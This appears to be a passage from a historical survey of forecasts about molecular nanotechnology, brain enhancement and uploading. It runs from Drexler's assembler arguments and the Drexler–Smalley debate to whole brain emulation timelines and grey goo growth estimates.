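Drexler began his argument with living cells. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, he describes proteins as machines whose parts are very small clumps of atoms. Proteins are lumpy and unusually flexible, but they do useful work. The closest natural equivalent of an assembler is the ribosome, which joins amino acids into a protein in the order that a gene specifies. Genetic engineers already reprogram ribosomes to make new proteins. Cells therefore show that a programmable machine can build molecules piece by piece, but not that one could build diamond or steel, which no cell makes. The chemist Richard Smalley later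 attacked this gap in the argument.

Researchers then needed a first tool of their own. One candidate was the designed proteins of Drexler's 1981 paper, which he thought would avoid the obstacles facing conventional microtechnology. Chemists could not predict how a natural protein chain would fold, but a designer could start with a shape and look for a chain that would fold into it predictably. By 1991 this had begun to work. Bill DeGrado's group at the chemical company Du Pont had designed a simple protein from scratch, and a Japanese institute had built one several times larger than any before it. DeGrado expected people to start thinking about designing molecular devices within five to ten years.

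The other candidate was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle so close to a surface that a small current jumps the gap. Keeping the current constant makes the needle rise and fall over individual atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". The atoms were not chemically bonded in place, so the pattern lasted only near absolute zero. The needle is enormous compared with a molecule and can add only one piece at a time. Drexler and his co-authors pointed out that at one piece a second, it could not finish building a pinhead in the time since the Earth formed.

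Ordinary chemistry has the opposite weakness. A chemist handles billions of molecules at once but can't put any of them in a particular place, so they move about randomly until they happen to meet. An assembler would control molecules as the needle does, but in the quantities a chemist handles. This combination made the idea attractive, but it also meant that neither existing technique was close to it.

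In the last part of the argument, researchers use each generation of tools to build a better one. In Drexler's 2003 version, they would first use self-assembly, and perhaps scanning probes, to make molecular machines that work in liquid. These machines would give researchers limited control over where reactions happen, and they could use that control to build machines that offered more. At a Foresight meeting on 21 October 1994, Drexler had suggested an intermediate goal, a self-copying assembler with about 100 moving parts. *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994) reports the talk from another attendee's notes.

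Drexler thought this outcome was hard to avoid. *It's a Small, Small World*, an article in Reason by the science writer Ed Regis, gives Drexler's three premises. First, several independent routes led to an assembler. Second, each step along each route would pay for itself, for example in new drugs or catalysts, so the people taking it would not have to believe in assemblers. Third, once assemblers came within reach, the reward would be too large for anyone to refuse.

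The first premise was also his answer to the objection that projects always take longer than planned. He and his co-authors agreed that most do, but argued that the first of several competing projects to succeed will be faster than the average one. Suppose ten teams each have a 5% chance of success within fifteen years. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, but if all ten need the same missing piece of chemistry, it is still close to 5%. The argument therefore depends on how different the routes were, and all of them had to end with a machine that could make strong bonds in chosen places.

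The second premise is the weakest. A company that wants a better catalyst can stop when it has one, and it has no profit motive to go on to build an assembler. Drexler came to agree, at least in part. In 1994 he said that a coordinated effort would make progress faster, and by 2003 he was writing that uncoordinated science projects could not reach the goal. If that is right, the date depended mainly on whether anyone would fund and manage such an effort, which he could not predict by studying molecules.

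George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, objected that Drexler's "assembler" was only a name for something nobody knew how to make. Calvin Quate of Stanford had helped invent the atomic force microscope, a relative of IBM's instrument, and in 1986 he predicted that such probes would one day write patterns of molecular size. Even so, he told Regis that Drexler was "too far out".

### Why the change would be sudden

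Drexler expected assemblers to affect the economy so soon after the breakthrough that people would have very little time to prepare. His reasons did not depend on the date of the breakthrough.

Design-ahead means designing products for a technology before it exists. Engineers could model molecular gears and motors on a computer years before anyone could make them. When the first assembler worked, a stock of finished designs would be ready to build. Engineers normally improve a product's design while they learn to make it, which spreads the effects over many years.

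Another consideration was the speed of production. In his 1994 talk, Drexler imagined a robot arm joining two parts into an object the size of a bread box in about a second. Smaller arms would have made each of those parts from two parts half the size, and so on down to small molecules. A hundred such stages, at a second each, would turn 2¹⁰⁰ molecules into a finished object in 100 seconds. He also calculated that a manufacturing system weighing about 1 kg could make 1 kg of products an hour. If it could make all its own parts, the number of systems could double every hour, and one could become about 17 million in a day, given enough raw material.

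Tom McKendree, an engineering doctoral student, spent two months in Japanese laboratories, where researchers repeatedly told him they would take molecular nanotechnology seriously once someone had built one of the components that Drexler had modelled. In Foresight's newsletter, McKendree called this "understandable, but unwise". He argued that if many designs already existed when a breakthrough came, the time between the first component and large-scale use might be too short for anyone who had waited.

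Hanson, who had questioned Vinge's timetable, also doubted this one. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he compared the expected change to a helicopter picking up hikers and setting them down in a distant valley. Design-ahead is limited because designers can't test their designs. DeGrado told Drexler's team that a newly designed protein will probably fail to do what its designer wanted, and that a good design helps to show why. Untested designs for much more complicated machines would probably need a lot of repair.

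### The curve that dates something else

Forecasters could have extended one trend: the parts of computer chips had been shrinking steadily for decades, and it was easy to work out when they would reach the size of atoms. Patrick Arnett of IBM expected this in about 2020. Drexler used the trend at least once, in a short statement for *Wired* in 1993, archived by Elon University. He said that miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular dimensions.

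Kurzweil relied much more heavily on the miniaturization trend. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in length per decade, and concluded that most technology would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. At that rate, lengths fall by a factor of 31 in twenty years, so a part 3 micrometres long in 2003 would be just under 100 nanometres long in 2023. This is small enough to meet the usual definition of nanotechnology but still hundreds of atoms across.

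Drexler and his co-authors had explained in 1991 why the curve could not be used to predict when the assembler would arrive. Chipmakers add atoms to a surface and remove them in bulk, without controlling where each one goes, and refining this process doesn't let them place individual atoms. Drexler and his co-authors compared this to using bulldozers, which might help to build a watch factory but can't make the watches. Chemists can already make small molecules and need to build larger structures, whereas chipmakers need to build smaller ones.

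The curve therefore gives a date for chips with molecular-sized parts. It gives some indication of when industry will want to control individual atoms, and so perhaps of when it will fund the research, but not of when anyone will know how to do it. The paper also warned that using "nanotechnology" for very small microtechnology, as people had begun to do, would cause confusion. It did confuse forecasters, because a prediction of "nanotechnology by the 2020s" can come true without anyone building an assembler.

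### Fifteen years, twenty years and ten

Drexler disliked giving dates for molecular nanotechnology, but people always asked him for one. In a review of *Engines of Creation* for an MIT magazine, Moravec reported Drexler's early estimate of under fifty years and agreed with it. By 1991 Drexler and his co-authors expected general-purpose assemblers "in the early decades of the twenty-first century, perhaps in the first".

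At the Senate hearing of 26 June 1992, Gore asked what might exist by 2010 if nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler replied that he could calculate the behaviour of a molecular machine but not the progress of a research programme. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

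That points to 2007, but only weakly. An event with a one-in-four chance would not be surprising, so Drexler could have said this while thinking the applications would probably come later. It is also unclear whether his usual answer assumed the generous funding in Gore's question. Regis, writing in *Reason*, took the statement as a forecast that poverty, disease and physical labour might be gone within fifteen years, which is much more than Drexler had committed himself to.

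Two years later, in the talk that Vetter reported, he gave two figures and called both "conservative". He said that people who wanted to rely on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and people who feared a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. These figures put numbers on the 1991 book's advice to assume that the technology is far off when counting on its benefits and close when preparing for its dangers.

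The two figures don't contradict each other. Let F(t) be the probability that nanotechnology has arrived by year t. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs E, and each year of being ready too late costs L. The expected cost is lowest if one plans for the year in which

F(t) = E / (E + L)

A government and a company can hold the same belief about when molecular nanotechnology will arrive and still have reason to plan for different years. A government afraid of a rival's weapons loses far more by being late than by being early. If the loss from being late is nine times as large, it should plan for the year when the probability that the technology has arrived reaches 10%. A company that borrows money to build a business on assemblers may go bankrupt if they don't arrive on time. If its loss from being early is nine times its loss from being late, it should wait for the year when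 the probability reaches 90%.

Drexler gave no percentages, but if his ten and twenty years were the 10% and 90% points, the middle of the range would be about fifteen years, which matches what he told the Senate. He would also have been 80% confident that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2004 and 2014, a narrow range for someone who thought that timetables could only be guessed at.

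One of his two arguments against a much later date was to ask anyone who thought nanotechnology was still 100 years away what researchers would be doing between 2035 and 2045 that was so difficult. This is a fair challenge to a round number, but researchers normally can't name obstacles in advance, and a planner in 1994 could not have known which experiments would fail in 2040.

Drexler's other argument was a reply to people who remembered similar promises about AI and fusion power. He said those fields had fundamental scientific questions to settle, such as what intelligence is, while nanotechnology needed only engineering. Much of his confidence about dates depended on this distinction. If the chemistry of assemblers was an open scientific question, as Smalley came to argue, then nanotechnology also had a fundamental question to settle, like AI and fusion.

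Some of his allies expected it sooner. John Walker of Autodesk, one of Foresight's early donors, said in the 1991 book that the revolution might happen within the decade and perhaps start within five years. He based this on researchers' rapid progress on every route at once.

### The Wired panel and later dates

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked Drexler, Smalley, the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall when they expected several milestones in nanotechnology. Their dates for a molecular assembler ranged from 2000, given by Smalley, to 2025, with a mean of 2011.

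The mean is less informative than it looks. Without Smalley's answer it would be about 2014, and without the latest answer it would be 2007 or 2008. The panel's answers ranged from five to thirty years after 1995, a sixfold difference among people who had all thought about the subject. *Wired* also chose people who were working on nanotechnology or sympathetic to it. Whitesides, who doubted that anyone knew how to begin, was not on the panel.

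The panel also gave dates for nanocomputers, cell repair, a commercial product and laws on nanotechnology. These depend on the assembler to very different degrees. Drexler thought cell repair machines much harder than diamond window panes or even a spacecraft that reaches orbit in a single stage, because nobody knew in detail how to design them. They should therefore come well after the first assembler. A commercial product could come long before the assembler if a new catalyst or coating counts. A law could also be passed without one. Congress passed a nanotechnology act in 2003, mainly to organise and fund research, but whether this meets the forecast depends on what kind of law the panel meant.

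The most confident forecast came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the effects of molecular manufacturing. *Predicting the Future* (Treder, 2006) gave the group's estimate as "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020". Mike Treder, who helped run the group, thought it had solid grounds for this estimate but acknowledged that others would disagree. In the same article, he advised readers to trust a prediction less the more distant its date.

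If "likely" by 2015 means 60% and "almost certainly" by 2020 means 95%, the forecast implies that nanotechnology would still have a nearly 90% chance of arriving by 2020 even if it had not arrived by 2015. But a failure to arrive by 2015 would suggest that the problem was harder than the group had thought, which should have made arrival in the next five years seem less likely.

| Year stated | Forecaster | What would arrive | Date |
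|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Drexler and co-authors | general-purpose assemblers | early decades of the 21st century, perhaps the first |
| 1991 | Walker | start of the molecular engineering revolution | within the decade, perhaps within five years |
| 1992 | Drexler | major, large-scale applications | 2007 "would not be surprising" |
| 1993 | Drexler | electronic devices of molecular size | around 2015 |
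| 1994 | Drexler | nanotechnology, for planning | 2004 if fearing a rival, 2014 if counting on benefits |
| 1995 | *Wired* panel | molecular assembler | 2000 to 2025, mean 2011 |
| 2003 | Kurzweil | most technology at the nanometre scale | 2020s |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | advanced nanotechnology | 2025 |
| 2006 | Treder | molecular manufacturing | likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 |

In 2018 James Lewis of the Foresight Institute looked back at the 1994 figures, saw no sign that anyone was close to perfecting such a machine, and asked whether it always appears to be about twenty years away. The forecasts roughly fit that pattern. The predicted wait was fifteen years in 1992, sixteen on average for the panel in 1995, and twenty for Kurzweil in 2005. Lewis was writing about the science historian James Burke, who in 2013 expected home fabricators to be common by 2042, 29 years later. If the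 forecasters had been following a path with known milestones, the predicted wait should have shortened as researchers passed them.

### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow, cage-shaped molecules of pure carbon. For years he was one of Drexler's most valuable supporters. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 started him on nanotechnology, and he gave copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University when he wanted them to invest in the field. He also suggested that two thin carbon tubes, which he called "nanofingers", might pick up an atom between them like chopsticks. Smalley was the keynote speaker at Foresight's conference in November 1997, when Pescovitz found in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications were still scarce.

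By 1999 mainstream scientists were moving into the field and using "nanotechnology" in their own sense. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described Foresight's next conference as packed with prestigious chemists and other scientists, and asked whether they would leave Drexler behind. Smalley became a leading advocate of a national research programme. He worried that frightening stories about self-copying machines, including a widely read 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, would turn the public against it.

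In September 2001, Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible for two reasons. The "fat fingers" problem was that an assembler would need to hold several atoms at once in a very small space to control a chemical reaction, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so not enough of them would fit. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and might not detach.

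Drexler answered in an open letter, and the two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their four letters. Drexler mainly replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position reactive molecules rather than single atoms. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place during a reaction, so each atom does not need its own finger. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

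Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, writing that an assembler that used something like an enzyme would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. Living things can't make crystals of silicon, steel, copper or aluminium, so a water-based assembler could not build a radio or a laser. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

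Drexler replied that molecular manufacturing would be mechanical rather than biological. His factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning arms, without enzymes or swarms of free-roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and may react wherever they touch. In his factories, machinery would bring two chosen molecules together at a chosen angle and keep everything else away. If a pair gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose different conditions or a different product.

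This did not satisfy Smalley. He thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction but not the desired one, which requires all the atoms involved to move in a coordinated way. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that the reactions that would work reliably were likely to make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because the 2001 objections apply to a machine that picks up single atoms, which is closer to Smalley's own chopsticks than to Drexler's published designs. Smalley's claim about water was also too broad. A National Research Council committee later cited enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life, and noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in watery surroundings.

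But Smalley's final objection was better than his first. Whether assemblers are possible depends on which reactions work when a machine positions the molecules, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. Even a few such reactions might be enough. In 1994 Ralph Merkle of Xerox, who worked on the theory with Drexler, thought that four tools could build almost any rigid structure of carbon and hydrogen. One would remove a hydrogen atom, another would add one, and the other two would add carbon. If all four worked reliably, an assembler could be possible even if Smalley was right that few reactions would work. Only experiments could settle this, and none of those described in the letters did.

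Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* took a middle position. It described self-copying machines that devour the Earth as improbable, but said that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits and that the open question was how best to achieve it.

The exchange also showed that nearly all the forecasts gave a date for assemblers without allowing for the chance that they were impossible. Someone who thought there was even a one-in-five chance that Smalley was right could not have said "almost certainly by 2020". Over six years, Smalley himself had gone from expecting an assembler within five years to calling it impossible, which suggests that he had little basis for his 1995 date. Drexler closed his open letter with Smalley's remark that when scientists say something is possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, and when they say it is impossible, they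 are probably wrong.

### What the National Academies concluded

In his letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. The 2003 act required something similar, a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could make materials and devices. The study committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider molecular manufacturing too. It published its conclusions in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

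Self-assembly was feasible within limits. Manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors, and a bacterial ribosome will assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If one join in a million goes wrong, a product with a million joins comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and a product with ten million joins almost never does.

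The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that machines that place molecules might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Such machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects cheaply. Drexler had given technical arguments that they could achieve all of this, and the committee accepted that he used established science. But it found few experiments on the central ideas, and it pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

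The existing experiments were encouraging but very small. One group had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another had used one to remove selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then put single phosphorus atoms into the crystal at those sites. These results are evidence against the claim that positional chemistry requires an enzyme in water. But the methods are extremely slow and a long way from producing a machine that could build another machine.

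The committee gave no date for molecular manufacturing, only a timetable for chipmaking. If the smallest feature factories could make kept halving every five years, from 90 nanometres, industry would work at the scale of atoms in about forty years, or around 2046. Arnett had expected the same trend to reach that scale by about 2020. The committee added that silicon transistors would stop working before they became that small, so chipmakers might have no reason to keep shrinking them.

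Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the review optimistically. The committee favoured funding experiments to test the theory and suggested looking for early ones that would be useful in their own right. But it did not endorse the goal as achievable, and it said the existing arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published its "almost certainly by 2020" forecast in the same year.

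The committee compared Drexler's work with that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space travel by rocket in 1903. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

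## Dates for uploading, brain enhancement and genetic engineering

There are fewer published dates for improving human minds than for AI or the assembler, and some of the most detailed proposals give none. In 1993 Vinge gave a single window, 2005 to 2030, for all four of his routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, networks, interfaces and biology. Having several routes made him more confident. But he also noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would delay all three. Drexler's argument that many paths lead to an assembler had the same weakness.

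### Vinge's case for amplification

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces might also lead to superhuman intelligence, and to choose some projects for that reason, but he didn't want AI to lose funding.

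Besides the chess teams and brain implants, he proposed programs that let a person steer mathematical searches normally left to computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He also wanted office networks that would make a team cleverer than its members, partly by separating people's expertise from their egos. He warned that in politics such software would only strengthen whoever wrote its rules. The internet was developing fastest of all, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first. He believed that the computer systems of the day would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice administrators shared on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

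A Singularity that arrives this way is hard to date because a person with tools improves a little every year, whereas a machine, at least in principle, either can or cannot outthink a person. If Vinge's PhD with a workstation already beat every written test, a forecaster would need a higher threshold for calling the pair superhuman, and Vinge did not give one.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but he was not convinced. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have inherited a deadly attitude to competition from millions of years of evolution, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He was sure only that amplification might give people more options. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the 2005 to 2030 window and thought that abrupt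 amplification would not be especially safe, though it might also happen gradually. By then he had dropped biology from his list of routes and added networks of tiny sensors and processors embedded in everything.

### Neurohacking and engineered children

The Extropians had more immediate ambitions for improving the mind. Finney (1997) recalled that they had discussed flashing-light devices, artificial languages and "smart drugs" on their email list, and more recently Yudkowsky's idea of altering growing children by surgery or chemistry. Yudkowsky called this neurohacking. He said he had coined the word independently but credited David Pearce, who wrote about using drugs to abolish unhappiness, with inventing the field.

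Yudkowsky (1996) argued in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The law is named after the mouse in the story *Flowers for Algernon*. If a simple mutation made people much more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have spread already. Anyone who wants a large improvement must therefore accept a drawback, or combine many changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another. Some drawbacks might be tolerable, because what helps people to have descendants is not always what they want.

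Yudkowsky's own plan was to strengthen one mental ability and accept that others would weaken. He supposed that particular emotions evolved to switch on particular abilities, so that despair, for example, makes people analyse causes. Reasoning is spread widely across the brain, but many emotions have a known location where a surgeon could place a stimulator of the kind developed for epilepsy. Constant stimulation in childhood would make the brain assign more neurons to the chosen ability and fewer to others, producing a "Specialist" who was brilliant at one kind of thinking and worse at the rest. Yudkowsky had no experimental evidence for the link between emotions and abilities, and he conceded that nobody could predict the side effects. He suggested testing constant stimulation on chimpanzees for a year before trying it on children.

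In August 1999 another list member, Robert Bradbury, gave better than even odds that Yudkowsky would get the chance to neurohack adults by about 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that this was too late. Adults would need only a few months to adjust but would gain much less than children. A true Specialist had to start as a child, ideally as an infant, and would probably not be useful before the age of 11 or at full strength before 15. He thought the Specialists might miss the Singularity even if work began the next day. In January he had written in *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he expected nanotechnology to arrive before neurohackers could overcome this delay.

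These figures are optimistic, because Yudkowsky assumed Specialists would reason like adults unusually early. A child whose parents had chosen better genes would still have to grow up and train, which takes about twenty years. For such people to contribute by 2030, the end of Vinge's window, doctors would have needed a safe method by about 2010. Researchers would also have to wait years to learn whether each change had worked, so a second, improved generation would come even later. By contrast, the first step in Yudkowsky's feedback series for machines took eighteen months.

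Moravec thought genetic engineering was a dead end. In *After Life*, an adaptation of *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) points out that engineered people would still be made of protein, which survives only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. He wrote that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot" once engineers could build with any material.

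### Two ways to copy a brain

Moravec preferred uploading and described it as an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top layer and record its signals, and the surgeon writes a program that behaves like that layer. The patient then presses a button that lets the program temporarily take over from the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

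Moravec had the surgeon work in layers to address a worry about identity, since the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. He said quicker methods were conceivable. He estimated when the computer in this story would exist, but not when the surgeon would.

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) focused on what uploading would require: a computer with enough power, a way to take a brain apart and record every unit and connection, and a good model of how each kind of unit responds to its inputs. The units might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. With all three requirements met, an engineer could build a working copy without knowing how the brain produces thought. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do by understanding the program's language but not the program itself.

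Moravec's surgeon, by contrast, relies on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture". People who understood the brain that well could probably use the knowledge to build an AI directly. Hanson's version of uploading can come before AI only if the small parts of a brain are much easier to understand than the whole. After nine years of AI research, he thought this likely, but he acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed.

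An uploaded worker also avoids the delay that makes genetic engineering slow. Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and can start work as soon as somebody pays for a computer to run it. If even a few lawyers keep agreeing, their copies drive the wage down to the lowest that any of them will accept. Hanson (2012) suggested in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that an economy able to make workers in factories might double every month or week, instead of every fifteen years.

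### The 2008 roadmap

The first detailed attempt to date uploading, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), came after the movement's main period. It drew on a 2007 workshop in Oxford whose participants included Hanson and Merkle. Sandberg and Bostrom called uploading "whole brain emulation", and their three requirements were close to Hanson's: scanning a brain, interpreting the scans to build a model, and running the model. They expected technicians to preserve a dead brain, slice it and image it with something like an electron microscope.

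They did not know how much detail a model would need, so they calculated a date for each level of detail. The table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a model of a human brain at normal speed. One column assumes that computing gets ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, based on the trend for supercomputers, and the other assumes that this takes 6.4 years, based on the trend for ordinary computers.

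| What the model includes | Operations a second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their connections and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also electrical activity within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most workshop participants thought the answer was in one of the first three rows. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across those rows, which moves the date by 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second row is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend this requires a much bigger budget, since the date is 2068 with $1 million and 2049 with $1 billion.

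These dates are for computers, and they share the main fault of Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this fairly openly in the roadmap. Computer makers had a mass market and a long record of steady improvement, but few people were working on scanning large volumes of brain tissue or inferring a synapse's function from an image. Sandberg and Bostrom considered those fields the hardest to forecast. They also accepted that emulation might be impossible in practice if small-scale events in the brain affect thought in ways that no simplified model can capture.

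### Why the last technology matters

The order in which scanning, modelling and computing power mature determines how much warning people get before the first human brain emulation. If computing power came last, researchers would already be able to scan and model brains, so they would emulate each animal as soon as computers were powerful enough. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, and on the roadmap's two trends its emulation would come 11 to 19 years before a human one. A macaque's would come three to five years before. Anyone following the news would then expect human emulation next.

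If brain models are the last technology needed for uploading, computers powerful enough to run them will already exist. A small project could then go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans very quickly, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought society might have little time to consider the prospect. If scanning comes last, the change could be sudden or gradual. It would be sudden if scanning had been held up by a missing invention, but if the microscopes worked and were merely slow, investors or governments could set the pace by deciding how many to buy.

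Hanson had used similar reasoning to argue for speeding up uploading. He expected that if governments delayed it while computers kept improving, the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and would run faster, so the transition would be more abrupt and the first few people to upload would have a larger advantage over everyone else. This argument fails if computing stalls too. He thought a delay would make the transition to nanotechnology less abrupt, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up, unless engineers used the time to design products in advance.

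### How a slip in one date moves the others

Uploading arrives only when the last of its requirements does:

upload date = latest of (scanning, brain models, computing power)

Many people, including Krieger and colleagues, expected scanning to depend on nanotechnology. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* gives the robot surgeon billions of nanometre-sized fingers, which nobody could make without something like an assembler. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec complained that examining a working brain in detail was very tedious and hoped for new instruments. In Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, scanning by "nanobots", or microscopic robots, is part of finding out how the brain works.

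If advanced nanotechnology arrives in 2025, as Kurzweil expected, and engineers need five more years to build a brain scanner with it, the scanner is ready in 2030. Assuming the models are ready by then too, the last requirement is the computer, which the table dates to 2033, so uploading arrives that year. If nanotechnology slips by ten years, the scanner arrives in 2040 and so does uploading, only seven years later than before. Computing becomes about 80 times cheaper in those seven years, so for the same money the first upload could think 80 times as fast as a person, or there could be 80 uploads.

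The delay is shorter if another technology can replace nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom planned for improved microscopes and treated nanotechnology as a possible shortcut. In the example above, if microscopists had a scanner by 2033, when the computer is ready, uploading would arrive that year no matter how late the assembler was.

The date of uploading also depends on AI. Drexler had argued that automated engineering would speed up the design of molecular machines, so a delay in AI could delay nanotechnology and then uploading. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to help AI in turn, by building the computer for a seed AI. If each technology only makes the other easier, early success in one brings both forward, but neither would ever arrive if each strictly needed the other first. Early AI might still leave uploading without a purpose, because companies would have less reason to copy human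 workers. However, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a powerful AI could also speed up the neuroscience needed for uploading.

Kurzweil's forecasts for human enhancement depend heavily on nanobots. He told WNYC Studios that in the 2030s nanobots in the brain would provide virtual reality from within. Miles reported in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'* that he also expected them to connect brains to the internet and back up people's memories that decade. According to Nautilus, he predicted in a later book atom-by-atom control of matter in about the 2030s, and rebuilt bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. He based his date for the Singularity, 2045, on the price of computers, so it does not depend on nanobots. If nanobots arrived late, machines could still become a billion times more powerful than humanity by then, but people would not have merged with them.

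## Accidents and terrorism with self-replicating technology

Kurzweil's plans for the human brain called for billions of nanobots, which assemblers that copied themselves could supply. This ability also changed how people thought about danger. A self-copying machine, or replicator, could start as a single tiny device, and the harm it did would depend on how long it kept copying itself before something stopped it, rather than on how many somebody had made, as with ordinary weapons.

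### Drexler's 69 billion copies

Drexler's best-known example, from *Engines of Creation*, is a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his estimate of how long it would take to copy itself. Drexler calculated that its arms, tape readers, chemical processors and computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

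Each copy starts copying too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. If they consist mostly of carbon, they weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total, as much as a coarse grain of sand. If they kept copying themselves at the same rate, they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth after about 38.

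The last figure is impossible, because the machines would run out of material first. Drexler's replicator depends on the chemicals in its bottle and stops when it has used them up. To keep copying itself outside the bottle, it would have to find raw material, break it down and get enough energy to do both.

Errors slow the growth less than one might expect. Freitas and Merkle point out that calculations like this one treat replicators as immortal, whereas real ones would probably wear out or suffer damage. If half of all copies don't work, the population grows by half every 1,000 seconds instead of doubling. After ten hours there are about 2 million machines instead of 69 billion, but the population still reaches 69 billion after about 17 hours. Faults stop the growth only if the average machine makes no more than one working copy before it breaks down.

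In 1986, Drexler warned about replicators that could live in the wild, such as tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem, as a reminder that replicators could wipe out all other life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. The machines would not have to be grey or gooey.

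### How fast could grey goo spread?

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex in Texas, made the first detailed attempt to calculate the limits of grey goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed that grey goo would eat living things because they contain carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains very little of either.

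The smallest machine he thought could do this would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the copying, the machine and its copies would use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours.

Self-replicating machines that escaped from a single laboratory would need about a month to spread around the world on a wind of 10 metres a second. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

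Scarce chemical elements could slow self-replication. Drexler's designs contain so much more sulphur than living things do that gathering it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. Freitas thought designers could probably reduce such shortages by choosing other materials.

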